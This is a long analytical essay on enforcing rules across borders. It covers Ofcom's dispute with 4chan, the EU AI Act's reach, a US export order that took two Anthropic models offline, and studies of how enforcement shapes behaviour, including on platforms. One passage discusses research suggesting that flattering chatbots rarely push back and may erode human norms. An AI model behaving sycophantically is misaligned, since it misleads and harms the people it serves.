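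That is correct about what the Act requires, and 4chan could have complied by checking the ages of only its British visitors or by blocking them. But complying would have changed how an American company ran an American website. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that 4chan's lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster when Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000 it had levied in March.

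4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, had already sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. According to the law firm Covington (2025), they asked the court to declare the Act unenforceable against them and issue two permanent injunctions. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional right to free speech and their protections against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. They also relied on an American statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The law firm Katten recounts that they said Ofcom's orders had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had served them by email instead of through the treaty that governs legal assistance between the two countries.

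Ofcom did not need to answer the constitutional arguments because the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally bars people from suing foreign governments or their agencies in American courts. MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025) quotes Ofcom's motion to dismiss, which relied on that immunity. The forums pointed to an exception for commercial activity. They argued that the Constitution lets only private parties moderate content in the United States, so Ofcom must have been acting as a private party would. Ofcom replied that regulation is a sovereign activity regardless of what the American Constitution allows.

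On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras accepted Ofcom's argument and dismissed the case. He wrote that the forums wanted the American courts to serve "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Curcio stresses that Contreras did not rule on whether Ofcom's demands were constitutional or whether its fines could be collected (*4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, 2026). The forums could raise their objections in Britain, or in an American court if Ofcom ever asked one to enforce a judgment.

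Contreras nevertheless hinted strongly at how that would go. Because the forums say they have nothing abroad, Ofcom would probably have to collect in the United States. Contreras cited a 1995 case in which the same court refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. He added that if a British judgment were penal, the forums "may find a receptive audience before American courts" even if the judgment did not violate the Constitution.

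The second hint may matter more than the first because it does not depend on free speech. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and the Supreme Court later explained that a penal law punishes an offence against the public instead of compensating a private person. By that test, a regulator's fine for missing age checks looks penal, as would a fine under a law that Americans thought reasonable.

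These remarks do not bind later courts, because the court decided the case on immunity. Byrne, who represents both forums and so is not neutral, says neither side had briefed the question of penal judgments. But Byrne also calls the case finished "for all practical purposes", and Ofcom seems to have little reason to risk a formal defeat for £520,000.

### What the fines achieved

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a House of Commons committee on 20 October 2026 that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point "have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money" (quoted in Byrne). *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report by the political website Guido Fawkes that companies had paid only two of eleven fines. Griffiths had told the Lords that Ofcom had fined eleven providers, so the figure is the number of providers fined, not the number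 of fines.

Ofcom's fines had raised very little money, but according to Guido Fawkes, four of the nine sites that had not paid were blocking British users, while three were carrying on as before. That leaves two unaccounted for.

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the same hearing that the goal was "genuinely changing behaviours" and not just fines, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Ofcom has an obvious reason to say this, given its poor record of collecting fines, but some sites have changed their behaviour. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and announced at the same time that the site had introduced checks. Katten reports that Kiwi Farms began blocking British users while it was suing Ofcom, and that Ofcom suspended its investigation.

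Byrne unintentionally provides more evidence for Cheshire's view. By Byrne's count, Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, all of them Byrne's clients. Some of the others may have answered a letter and changed nothing. But if the count is roughly right, most of the platforms chose not to defy a regulator that would have struggled to collect any money from them. Some may hope to do business in Britain one day, and others may find it cheaper to reply than to hire a lawyer.

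The largest companies fight Ofcom in Britain because they have offices and money there. In February 2026 Ofcom demanded detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had seen harmful content. The companies challenged the demands in the High Court and lost in October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026).

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue. For a company that earns 5 per cent of its revenue in Britain, the maximum is twice what it earns there in a year. Fines this large give a company a reason to take British law seriously when it makes decisions about its global product, even though they punish only breaches affecting British users. Meta has challenged the formula in court, arguing that Ofcom wrongly gave itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of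 magnitude", according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*.

### Each side looks for a way round

Ofcom wants more power over what happens inside Britain. It can already ask a British court for "business disruption measures", which cut off a site's British income or block the site in Britain. But it can do so only while the site is breaking the rules, and it can't use these measures to enforce an unpaid fine. Griffiths suggested that Parliament remove both restrictions and make urgent interim orders easier to get.

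None of this would require a foreign court's help, because the orders would bind companies that operate in Britain. The orders would work best against a site like 4chan, which still wants British visitors. A site that already blocks them would lose little if British internet providers blocked it too, though a standing order would stop it from quietly coming back. Byrne says 4chan has already "priced that in" and would regard a block as Britain exercising its right to censor its own people. VPN users could get round the block.

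The forums' supporters want Congress to take away the immunity that defeated their lawsuit. The GRANITE Act, introduced in both the House and the Senate, would let Americans sue foreign agencies that try to censor them, according to Byrne, whose account Tsai reproduces. The HOMEFRONT Act would do something similar. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress does not pass them.

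Such a law would let the forums sue the British regulator, which Contreras refused to allow. Supporters can reasonably say that blocking the collection of fines is not enough, because even a fine that cannot be collected can frighten a small company into obeying, and most small companies cannot find lawyers who will work for free. But the bill would make British officials answer to American courts for decisions they took in London under British law, which is much the same reach across borders that its supporters object to. Other countries could respond by removing the immunity of American agencies.

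In 1980, Britain was passing laws to protect its companies from foreign penalties, and now the United States is in that position. Neither country has a consistent principle about how far laws should reach. Each tends to insist on territorial limits when the other's rules affect it.

### Article 2 of the EU's AI Act

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and to organisations in the EU that use AI systems. It also applies to providers and users outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

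The last provision is meant to prevent an easy evasion. Suppose a German employer sends job applications to a contractor outside the EU, which ranks them with an AI system and sends back a shortlist. The system never enters the EU market and nobody in Germany operates it, but its ranking determines who gets an interview there. Under Article 2, the contractor must follow the Act's rules for hiring systems once they take effect.

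Read literally, the provision could cover far more than that, including a report that an analyst in Chicago writes with AI for American clients, if one of them forwards it to a colleague in Paris. The Act's preamble suggests a narrower reading, since it refers to output that is "intended to be used" in the EU. But a preamble only helps to interpret a law, and the binding article contains nothing about intention. Until courts settle the matter, cautious companies may comply when they do not have to.

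Article 2 determines who must follow the EU's rules, but not whether the EU can enforce them. The EU requires foreign providers of high-risk systems, and of most general-purpose models, to appoint a representative in the EU so that regulators have someone within their jurisdiction to deal with. Regulators can also order a system off the European market. But if the contractor in the example had no representative and no European assets, the EU would have the same trouble collecting a fine as Ofcom has. It would probably do better to pressure the German employer, which is also bound by the Act.

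Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would therefore have little effect on a night watchman AI built to prevent wars, even one that operated in Europe.

### When two models went offline everywhere

Ofcom struggles because the companies it wants to control are abroad. In June 2026 the US government had an advantage because the company it wanted to control was in San Francisco, even though most of the people it wanted to affect were abroad.

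On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would need a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even one of its own employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

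By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for every customer. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order had not called for a general shutdown. Anthropic said it did this to be sure of complying. French engineers in Paris and Boston lost access, as the government intended. Americans in Boston lost it too, although the government had no objection to Americans using the models in the United States.

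Americans lost access because the rule depended on nationality. Software can usually tell which country a user is in, but two people in the same Boston office may have different passports. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, according to *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), from the press-release service EIN Presswire. It might have built a way to do so with a few months' notice, but it had 90 minutes, so it could only turn the models off or leave them on and risk a serious violation. How hard it is for a company to treat customers differently depends on how much time it has as well as on its technology.

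On 26 June the government allowed listed American companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026). It withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day.

The legal basis for the order was uncertain. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, the government was most likely relying on its export regulations, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose such controls on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. The department had often sent these letters to makers of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment over sales to China, according to Just Security.

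A hosted AI model does not fit this framework well. Customers send it questions and receive answers, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. The Harvard Law Review questions whether this kind of access counts as an "export" or a "release". The government might have had a better case for controlling particular answers, but the order applied to the models themselves. Anthropic complied the same evening, without waiting for a court ruling.

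The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as equipment that inspectors can trace by serial number. This is persuasive for software that anyone can copy. If Anthropic had published the models for download, a letter could not have recalled them. But when a model is hosted, the company that runs it is a chokepoint. Although the order was badly targeted and perhaps unlawful, it took effect around the world within hours.

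The United States cut off an engineer in Paris without needing a French court's help, and no French court could have restored the service. Borders protect people from a foreign government when it has to make someone abroad do something, such as hand over money or check visitors' ages, but they give almost no protection when someone in its own territory can withhold a service that people abroad depend on. As the world relies more on a few AI companies, governments will be able to enforce their rules this way more often.

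### An enforcer that needs no foreign court

When Ofcom has to ask an American judge for help, someone with different values and no loyalty to Ofcom examines its demand before anyone seizes property. This check works even if Ofcom is mistaken about how far its authority extends, and unlike a written list of duties, it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the mistake.

A night watchman would not face this check. If it destroyed an invading army's weapons on Russian soil, it would be exercising power in another state's territory, which the *Lotus* judgment forbids without permission. Russia could give permission in advance by signing the founding treaty. But a treaty cannot impose duties on countries that have not joined it, and under the 2025 proposal the major powers would do the negotiating. The watchman's actions against countries outside the treaty might be illegal, but its victims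 could win in court and still be unable to stop it.

Losing the check could also change what judges and officials ask an enforcer to do. Kennett declined to make a worldwide order partly because Americans would not have carried it out. If an AI could have deleted the videos from every server on Earth, Kennett would no longer have had that practical reason to decline, only the argument about respect for other countries. Judges and officials with less of that respect would have had little reason to hold back.

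Defenders of the night watchman can answer that foreign refusals also protect people who deserve no protection. Cheshire told the Commons committee that Ofcom had already reached the limits of its powers over a suicide forum. If a country refused to help stop the release of an engineered virus, millions of people could die, and the proposal is meant to prevent that by creating an enforcer that does not have to ask. The argument is much weaker for duties such as policing unfair negotiating tactics, where a foreign court might well have good reasons to disagree.

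So far, AI systems still need a government's cooperation. They run in data centres that some country can raid or disconnect, and the June order showed how quickly one government can do it. But that power belongs to the country where the servers and the company are. If an AI that enforces rules ran in the United States, American officials could turn it off, but a government elsewhere that thought the AI had exceeded its remit could only ask them to.

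## Whether people carry enforced norms into places without enforcement

A foreign court can refuse to collect a regulator's fine, but it can't stop people from bringing habits they formed under the regulator's rules. Whether they bring any depends on how enforcement changed their behaviour. If it only deterred them with the threat of punishment, they should return to their old behaviour where the regulator can't punish them. If it changed what they want to do, or what they expect of others, they should keep some of the new behaviour.

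Parking fines in New York provided a rough test, because until 2002 immunity let United Nations diplomats ignore them. The economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries ran up more unpaid tickets, so people seem to bring some norms from home. But when the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98 per cent. Comparing countries can't show that enforcement at home made some diplomats more law-abiding, since countries differ in many other ways. To show that, researchers have to choose who experiences enforcement, or find a situation where exposure to it is close to random.

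### An enforced game beside an unenforced one

In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017) had 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich play two identical games side by side on a screen. In each game, each of four group members received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each point a player gave returned only half a point to that player. Each player ended up with 40 points if everyone gave everything and 20 if nobody gave anything. A player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything got 50.

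The groups stayed together for 20 rounds. Some had no rule in either game. Others had a rule in one game that required each player to contribute all 20 points, and anyone who gave less lost all their income from that game for the round. In a third set, players voted every round on a minimum contribution for one game, and the lowest number anyone voted for became the rule. The other game never had a rule.

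Without a rule, average contributions fell from about 11.5 points in the first round to about 5 in the last. When the experimenters imposed the rule, players obeyed it 99.6 per cent of the time and contributed an average of 11.1 points more in the enforced game than groups without a rule. In the unenforced game next to it, they contributed 3.4 points more, or 30 per cent of the increase in the enforced game. When players voted on the rule, contributions rose by 8.1 points in the enforced game and 3.1 in the unenforced one, or 38 per cent as much.

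The spillover seems to have grown more because the rule tightened gradually than because players had consented to it. In groups that voted on the rule, the spillover averaged 1.1 points in the first five rounds and 4.6 in the last five, whereas it showed no clear trend under the imposed rule. But the groups that voted had also started with lenient rules and made them stricter. To separate the two explanations, Engl and colleagues imposed the same rising minimum on new groups that had no vote, and the spillover grew there too. It stayed modest and steady in groups that could vote only for no minimum or the full 20 points.

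Engl and colleagues also tested whether the players had changed. Before and after the 20 rounds, each player played one game with no rule. Players predicted a range for the others' average contribution, and earned more if the range was narrow and correct. They also stated how much they would give for each average the others might contribute, from 0 to 20 points. This separates their willingness to contribute from their expectations about others, because players state what they would give if the others averaged 15 points, for example, even if they think that is unlikely.

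Players who had experienced a rule expected more from others than players who had not, and were willing to give more in return for the same contribution from others. Both differences remained when players faced people they had never played with. This is good evidence that enforcement changed more than incentives, at least for the rest of the two-and-a-half-hour session.

However, the imposed rule did not turn selfish people into contributors. In the unenforced game, 78 per cent of contributions were above zero when the other game had an imposed rule, compared with 76 per cent when it had none. The spillover came from people who would have given something anyway and who now gave an average of 15.6 points instead of 11.5. Under the imposed rule, contributions to the unenforced game still fell from a peak of 14.5 points in the third round to 6.9 in the last.

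In the first round, players with an imposed rule gave less than one point more in the unenforced game than players without one. Hearing about the rule had little effect, and most of the difference in giving appeared after players had seen how the others behaved. In the 2021 published version of the study, Engl and colleagues again report a positive spillover and add that features of the institution can strengthen or limit it.

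### A banknote after a ticket inspection

*Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* (Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval, 2021) found the opposite in a study of 708 passengers on Lyon's buses and trams in 2017. About half had not validated a ticket or pass. A research assistant stood by the ticket machine and recorded who validated. When a passenger got off, a professional actor followed, pretended to pick up a five-euro note from the pavement behind them, and asked whether they had dropped it. Anyone who said yes was taking money that was not theirs.

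On some journeys, the transport company's inspectors happened to check everyone's tickets. The share of fare-dodgers who took the banknote was 53 per cent without an inspection and 67 per cent after one. The corresponding figures for payers were 32 and 51 per cent. These are increases of 14 and 19 percentage points, though Galeotti and colleagues describe them as 14 to 19 per cent of the base level. Relative to the base level, dishonesty rose by 27 per cent among fare-dodgers and 59 per cent among payers. Payers who had been inspected were about as likely to take the money as fare-dodgers who had not.

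The company chose where to send its inspectors, so the study is not a true experiment. If inspectors went to places where people were less honest, the comparison would exaggerate the inspectors' effect. But passengers could not easily predict inspections, and adjusting for time, area, tram line and the passenger's apparent age and wealth reduced the estimate for payers only from 19 points to 15.

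Wanting to recover a fine probably doesn't explain why people took the note. Paying passengers had no fine to recover, and fare-dodgers who paid on the spot were not significantly more likely to take the note than those who put off paying. Anger is another possible explanation. In a later survey of 160 paying passengers, those who had just met inspectors reported feeling slightly less happy and more nervous, but the differences could have been due to chance, and only 51 of the 160 had been inspected.

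Galeotti and colleagues favour the explanation that a dozen inspectors on one tram suggest to passengers that many people cheat, and that someone who thinks cheating is normal may feel less obliged to be honest. In support of this, passengers were more likely to take the note after meeting a larger team, and payers, who presumably had a better opinion of their fellow passengers to begin with, reacted more strongly to the team's size. But the estimates are too large to take literally. One implies that payers were 92 percentage points more likely to take the note after meeting more than ten inspectors than after meeting five or fewer.

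The survey also counts against this explanation. Payers who had just been inspected guessed that 29 per cent of passengers travelled without a valid ticket, and other payers guessed 31 per cent. If inspections had convinced people that cheating was widespread, the inspected group should have given the higher figure. Galeotti and colleagues answer that people may attend to other people's cheating only when they have a chance to cheat themselves, and that the survey could not test the effect of team size. That may be right, but the reason for the measured rise in dishonesty is still a conjecture.

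The study also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The actor approached passengers as soon as they left the vehicle, so their honesty may have returned to normal by the evening. It doesn't show that inspections fail to reduce fare evasion either, because Galeotti and colleagues did not measure whether passengers paid their next fare.

### What people learn from seeing a rule enforced

The studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other. The students in Maastricht and Zurich played with the same partners throughout, and the enforced and unenforced games were identical. The passengers in Lyon went from paying a fare to being offered a stranger's money. The Lyon study also compared people who had just seen ticket rules enforced with people who lived under the same rules but had not, whereas Engl and colleagues compared having a rule with having none. The most important difference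 seems to be that the students saw nearly everyone comply, while the passengers saw inspectors looking for cheats and sometimes catching them.

Experiments on past fines support the idea that other people's behaviour matters more than the penalty. In *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2018), pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. They played several rounds, then moved on to new partners. Before each new pairing, a computer decided at random whether players would be fined whenever they failed to cooperate. Players therefore had different histories of fines, unrelated to their character.

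Late in the session, a current fine raised cooperation by about 36 percentage points. A fine in the previous pairing, which no longer applied, still raised it by about 5. Almost all of this effect came from how the previous partner had behaved. Players were 13 points more likely to cooperate if their last partner had cooperated. Once Galbiati and colleagues controlled for this, the old fine added only about one point, which could easily be chance.

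Enforcement can therefore affect people who never experienced it. If a player's last partner had faced a fine in an earlier pairing with somebody else, the player was nearly 6 points more likely to cooperate. The fine had made the partner behave better for a while, even after that pairing ended, and the player had responded to the good behaviour. Such a chain could in principle spread a norm well beyond an enforcer's remit, but the evidence comes from a few hundred decisions in one laboratory. *Spillovers, Persistence and Learning* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three economists, gives the number of participants as 46.

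That paper also found the opposite effect early in the session, when players were still working out what the others were like. Among players currently facing a fine, 54 per cent cooperated if their previous pairing had no fines, compared with 38 per cent if it did. *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* (Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet, 2025) explains that fines make it hard to tell who is cooperative by nature and who is only avoiding a penalty.

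Suppose a newcomer thinks a group is equally likely to be generous or selfish. Without a fine, 80 per cent of people cooperate in a generous group and 20 per cent in a selfish one. With a fine, the figures are 95 and 60 per cent. If the newcomer sees somebody cooperate without a fine, the probability that the group is generous rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If there is a fine, it rises only to 95 / (95 + 60), or 61 per cent. If the newcomer instead sees somebody refuse to cooperate, the probability falls to 20 per cent without a fine and to 5 / (5 + 40), or 11 per cent, with one.

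When rules are enforced, good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of good character, but bad behaviour is strong evidence of bad character. The experiment fits the first claim. Meeting a cooperative partner rather than an uncooperative one raised later cooperation by 10 per cent if neither partner faced a fine, but by only 5 per cent if the cooperative one did. *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law* points out that when a group is less cooperative than its members had expected, fines can help them discover this sooner.

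In the extreme case of perfect enforcement, everybody cooperates whatever they are like, so the newcomer's estimate stays at 50 per cent however long the rule is in force. The group's members know no more about one another when the rule ends than when it began. The players in the Maastricht and Zurich experiment avoided this problem because they could also watch one another in the game without a rule.

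Historical evidence is divided as well. Galbiati and colleagues cite research finding that people in European regions are more cooperative today if their ancestors had better institutions. They also cite a study in central Africa that found people less inclined to follow rules where institutions had once been strong. Other explanations are much harder to rule out for effects that span centuries than for those measured in a short laboratory experiment.

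### Offences that move to the next street

Enforcement may change only where people offend, moving offences out of the enforcer's reach. Criminologists have looked for this displacement mostly in policing, but members of banned online communities can also regroup on another site.

In 2016 Bogotá doubled police patrols on some of its most dangerous streets and improved services such as street lighting and rubbish collection. Criminologists generally expected neighbouring streets to benefit too. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) tested this by randomly assigning 1,919 streets to different treatments, including eight months of extra patrols. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but in most cases crime, particularly property crime, seemed to move to neighbouring ones. In a 2019 version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues could rule out a reduction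 in total crime of more than 2 to 3 per cent.

A city that counts only crimes on patrolled streets will miss crimes that move elsewhere. If patrols prevent 100 burglaries on those streets but 80 happen around the corner instead, the police can truthfully report 100 fewer burglaries where they patrolled, although the city has only 20 fewer.

Violent crime may have followed a different pattern from property crime. The 2019 version reports signs of a 5 per cent fall in murders and rapes across the city, though this result is less certain than the displacement of property crime. Blattman and colleagues suggest that motive explains the difference. A thief who needs money will still need it on the next street, but someone stopped from starting a fight outside a bar may calm down before another opportunity arises. This is an interpretation, because the experiment varied patrols by street and did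 not test motives.

Speed cameras have an even more local effect. Many drivers brake for a camera and accelerate once they have passed it. In a 2017 study of cameras across Great Britain, the economist Cheng Keat Tang found fewer collisions and deaths close to the cameras, but the benefit faded with distance, and there were some signs of additional collisions further away. Drivers had evidently learned to slow down near the cameras but not elsewhere. Cameras that measure average speed between two points reduce the problem by enforcing the limit along a whole stretch of road, which amounts to enlarging the remit.

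Enforcement can also affect only the offence it targets. *Learning by doing*, a study of how offenders learn about criminal law, examined a French reform aimed at one type of reoffending. Publicity about the reform had no immediate effect on crime. People who had experienced the reform directly later committed significantly fewer of the targeted crimes but just as many other crimes. Their co-defendants seem to have learned from it too, but their other criminal associates did not, nor did defendants in other cases at the same trial session.

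These offenders behaved as one would expect if enforcement had changed only their incentives. They did not become more law-abiding generally, as the laboratory experiments might have suggested, or less honest, like the passengers in Lyon. This result may be the most relevant to enforcers who want to affect behaviour only within their remit, because it concerns real penalties and behaviour over a longer period. But people with criminal records are not typical, and they may resemble the players who contributed nothing regardless of what happened in the other game.

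### What would predict the direction

The best predictor of whether people carry a norm elsewhere is probably what enforcement shows them about how others behave. People are likely to behave better elsewhere if they see almost everyone obeying, especially if they also see others behave well without being forced to. They may behave worse if enforcement mostly draws their attention to offenders. No experiment described here varied what people saw while keeping the enforcement the same. The transport company in Lyon could run such an experiment cheaply by having its inspectors announce on some trams that nearly every passenger had a ticket. If the conjecture is right, passengers who paid on those trams should be less tempted by the banknote than those who paid on other trams.

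It also matters whether people under the rule keep dealing with one another. Good behaviour spread in the laboratory because players repaid it, to the same partners or to the next person they met. A driver passing a speed camera has no partner whose good behaviour could influence theirs. People who already know their group well also lose less when enforcement hides everyone's motives, so early strict enforcement might harm a new online community or town more than an established one.

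Whether enforcement displaces a forbidden activity depends on how badly people still want to do it and how easily they can do it elsewhere. With burglary, the desire is strong and moving elsewhere is easy. Companies are also more likely to move an activity abroad if it is profitable than if it resulted from carelessness.

People's feelings about the enforcer may also matter. Galeotti and colleagues mention an experiment by Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder in which monitoring employees' performance made them less punctual. The employees could get back at their employer by arriving late, so this kind of spillover harms the enforcer that causes it. Retaliation could not explain what happened in Lyon, where keeping a stranger's banknote did the transport company no harm. It also differs from the caution of people who stay well clear of an uncertain legal line, because the employees were less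 cooperative where the employer was not checking.

### When the authority is an AI

All these enforcers were human, or were machines that people had set up and understood as such. People might take a rule less seriously if they thought an AI had made it. Suri, Gächter and Kube tested this in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (2026). Each of 977 Americans saw 20 coins on a screen, which disappeared one per second. They could press a button at any time to stop this and keep ten cents for every coin left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds, so obeying cost them $1.20. There was no penalty for ignoring the rule, and obeying it helped nobody.

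Suri and colleagues told half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule and the other half that another user of the same survey website had. Both statements had some basis, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT and a group of users whether they would set such a rule, and some answers from each were yes. In the group told that ChatGPT chose the rule, 64.3 per cent obeyed it, compared with 63.9 per cent in the other group. The difference is negligible, and the sample was large enough to make a gap of more than 6.7 percentage points unlikely.

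Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to a fellow user, with average scores of 3.9 and 5.7 on an 11-point scale. Yet the two groups had similar beliefs about how many people would obey the rule and how others would regard somebody who broke it. In both groups, people were more willing to obey if they expected others to obey or to disapprove of disobedience. For ChatGPT's rule, 44 per cent said they would follow it if hardly anyone disapproved of breaking it, and 74 per cent said they would if nearly everyone disapproved.

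This is good evidence that attributing a harmless rule to an AI does not make people ignore it, but weaker evidence that they regard the AI as an authority. Suri and colleagues note that people obey such rules at similar rates whoever is supposed to have written them, and participants may have thought that the researchers wanted the rule followed. The experiment also did not include enforcement or test whether people followed the rule later in another setting. Still, if people's expectations of one another work the same way under an AI's rules, the findings about human enforcers are a reasonable starting point for predicting the effects of AI enforcers.

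People may also pick up habits from an AI that gives them no rules. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the term "norm leakage" for habits that people develop with chatbots and carry into their dealings with other people. A chatbot responds instantly, however long the conversation runs and however curt the user is. Someone who spends hours a day giving it orders might start to expect the same of colleagues. Gu and colleagues think flattering chatbots make this worse because they reward bluntness and seldom push back.

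The paper is an argument supported by other researchers' experiments, several of which found short-term effects. In one series, 1,261 participants talked to the same language model, but some thought it was an AI and others thought it was a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI made more demands, and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In another, with 4,171 participants, people who had played an economic game with uncooperative bots cooperated less with humans afterwards.

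Nobody has shown that such effects build up over months of use, or that flattery strengthens them. Gu and colleagues cite a four-week trial in which people who used a chatbot more also socialised less with other people. But the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people who were already lonely may have used it more. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the size and duration of norm leakage are unknown, and that a consistently polite or patient chatbot might have the opposite effect. Their suggested remedies, such as chatbots that calmly object to abuse and make it obvious that they are machines, are untested.

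Norm leakage as they describe it comes from an AI that obeys people, so it has little direct bearing on an AI that people have to obey. A more relevant experiment they cite found that people whom an AI had treated unfairly were afterwards less willing to punish a human wrongdoer who had no part in that treatment. If an enforcing AI had this effect, its mistakes could make people less willing to enforce norms themselves, for example by complaining about a queue-jumper or refusing to deal with a cheat. The AI could then end up with more enforcement to do. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment did not involve an AI enforcing rules.

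It is even harder to say what people would learn from a night watchman that made war impossible. Because it would work by prevention, people would seldom see anyone break the rule or be punished, so the discouraging effect of the inspections in Lyon seems unlikely. But they would not learn which governments would have kept the peace voluntarily, and a generation that had grown up under the watchman might have little basis for trusting other countries if it were switched off. Because the watchman would cover the whole world, an aggressor could not move to an unwatched place. But a government that still wanted to dominate its neighbour could switch from invasion to an embargo or bribery that the watchman had no authority to stop.

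## What platform rules change off the platform

Online platforms are the largest test so far of enforcement by software. They make rules for hundreds of millions of people, apply them mostly by machine, and can shut out a person or a whole community at once. Researchers can sometimes follow those people to other sites. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset of moderation decisions, includes people who kept their usernames when they moved from the discussion site Reddit to Voat, an imitation with looser rules.

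### How a platform enforces a rule

Moderation starts with a written policy, such as a ban on hate speech. People label thousands of example posts according to the policy, and engineers use them to train a classifier, a model that scores each new post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rule. The platform then sets score thresholds. Its software might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.8 and 0.95 to a human moderator, and leave the rest alone. Penalties usually escalate from deleting a post to suspending or closing an account. Reddit also penalises whole communities. It often quarantines a community first, which hides it from search results and shows visitors a warning, and bans it later if it does not reform. Users can usually appeal decisions they think are mistaken.

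The classifier's threshold for removing posts matters as much as the written policy. Suppose a million posts arrive in a day and 10,000 break the rule. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier might remove 9,000 of those but also 1 per cent of the innocent posts, or 9,900, so most of the posts it removes would be innocent. With a threshold of 0.95, it might remove only 6,000 posts that break the rule, but also only 990 innocent ones. The written policy does not determine which threshold is better, so the threshold becomes part of the rule, as it does with speed cameras. In *The Normative Power of Artificial Intelligence*, De Gregorio (2023) argues that machine-learning systems also develop norms of their own from experience.

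Narrow rules are especially hard to automate. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, used keyword patterns to search Voat for posts about Reddit's bans, and had a person check a sample. The patterns found 97 per cent of the broadly relevant posts but only 13 per cent of the posts about moving between the sites, and four fifths of the posts they flagged as being about moving were about something else. Current language models are much better at this than keyword patterns, but platforms also have harder rules to apply, such as one that forbids praising a massacre but allows people to report on it.

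Appeals correct some mistakes, but only account holders can make them. When many people banned from one website move to another, the users already there have nobody to appeal to.

### Where banned communities go

A ban could reduce the forbidden conduct overall, move it elsewhere, or leave a smaller group that behaves worse. More than one of these can happen at once, and a platform that looks only at its own pages will see an improvement in every case.

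In the summer of 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers mocked photographs of overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist community with more than 20,000. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) identified words that were unusually common in these communities and mostly used hatefully. They compared the communities' members with similar Reddit users. More members than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of these words by at least 80 per cent. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the parts of Reddit they moved to.

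This is good evidence that the conduct did not just move elsewhere on the platform, as property crime seems to have moved to nearby areas in Bogotá. Its main weakness is that a fixed list of words misses new insults. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also warn that the ban may have moved the behaviour to other sites.

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved off Reddit. Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who believed women would always reject them because of their looks, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, from posting. Organisers in each community set up a replacement website and urged members to join. The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

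Both communities shrank when they moved from Reddit to new sites. The_Donald lost about 14,400 posts a day, or 55 per cent of its earlier average, and about 65 per cent of its daily posters. Incels lost 73 per cent of its posts. The number of newcomers also fell, by about 30 per cent at The_Donald and by even more at Incels, which had been growing quickly. The average member posted more often on the new sites than on Reddit, but only because the keenest members were the ones who moved. Members whom the researchers could match by username posted less than before.

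The_Donald also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its usual targets, such as Democrats or communists, the share that a Google classifier scored as severely toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, or 42 per cent. The matched members also became more toxic, so the increase was not only due to milder members leaving. Incels showed no significant change.

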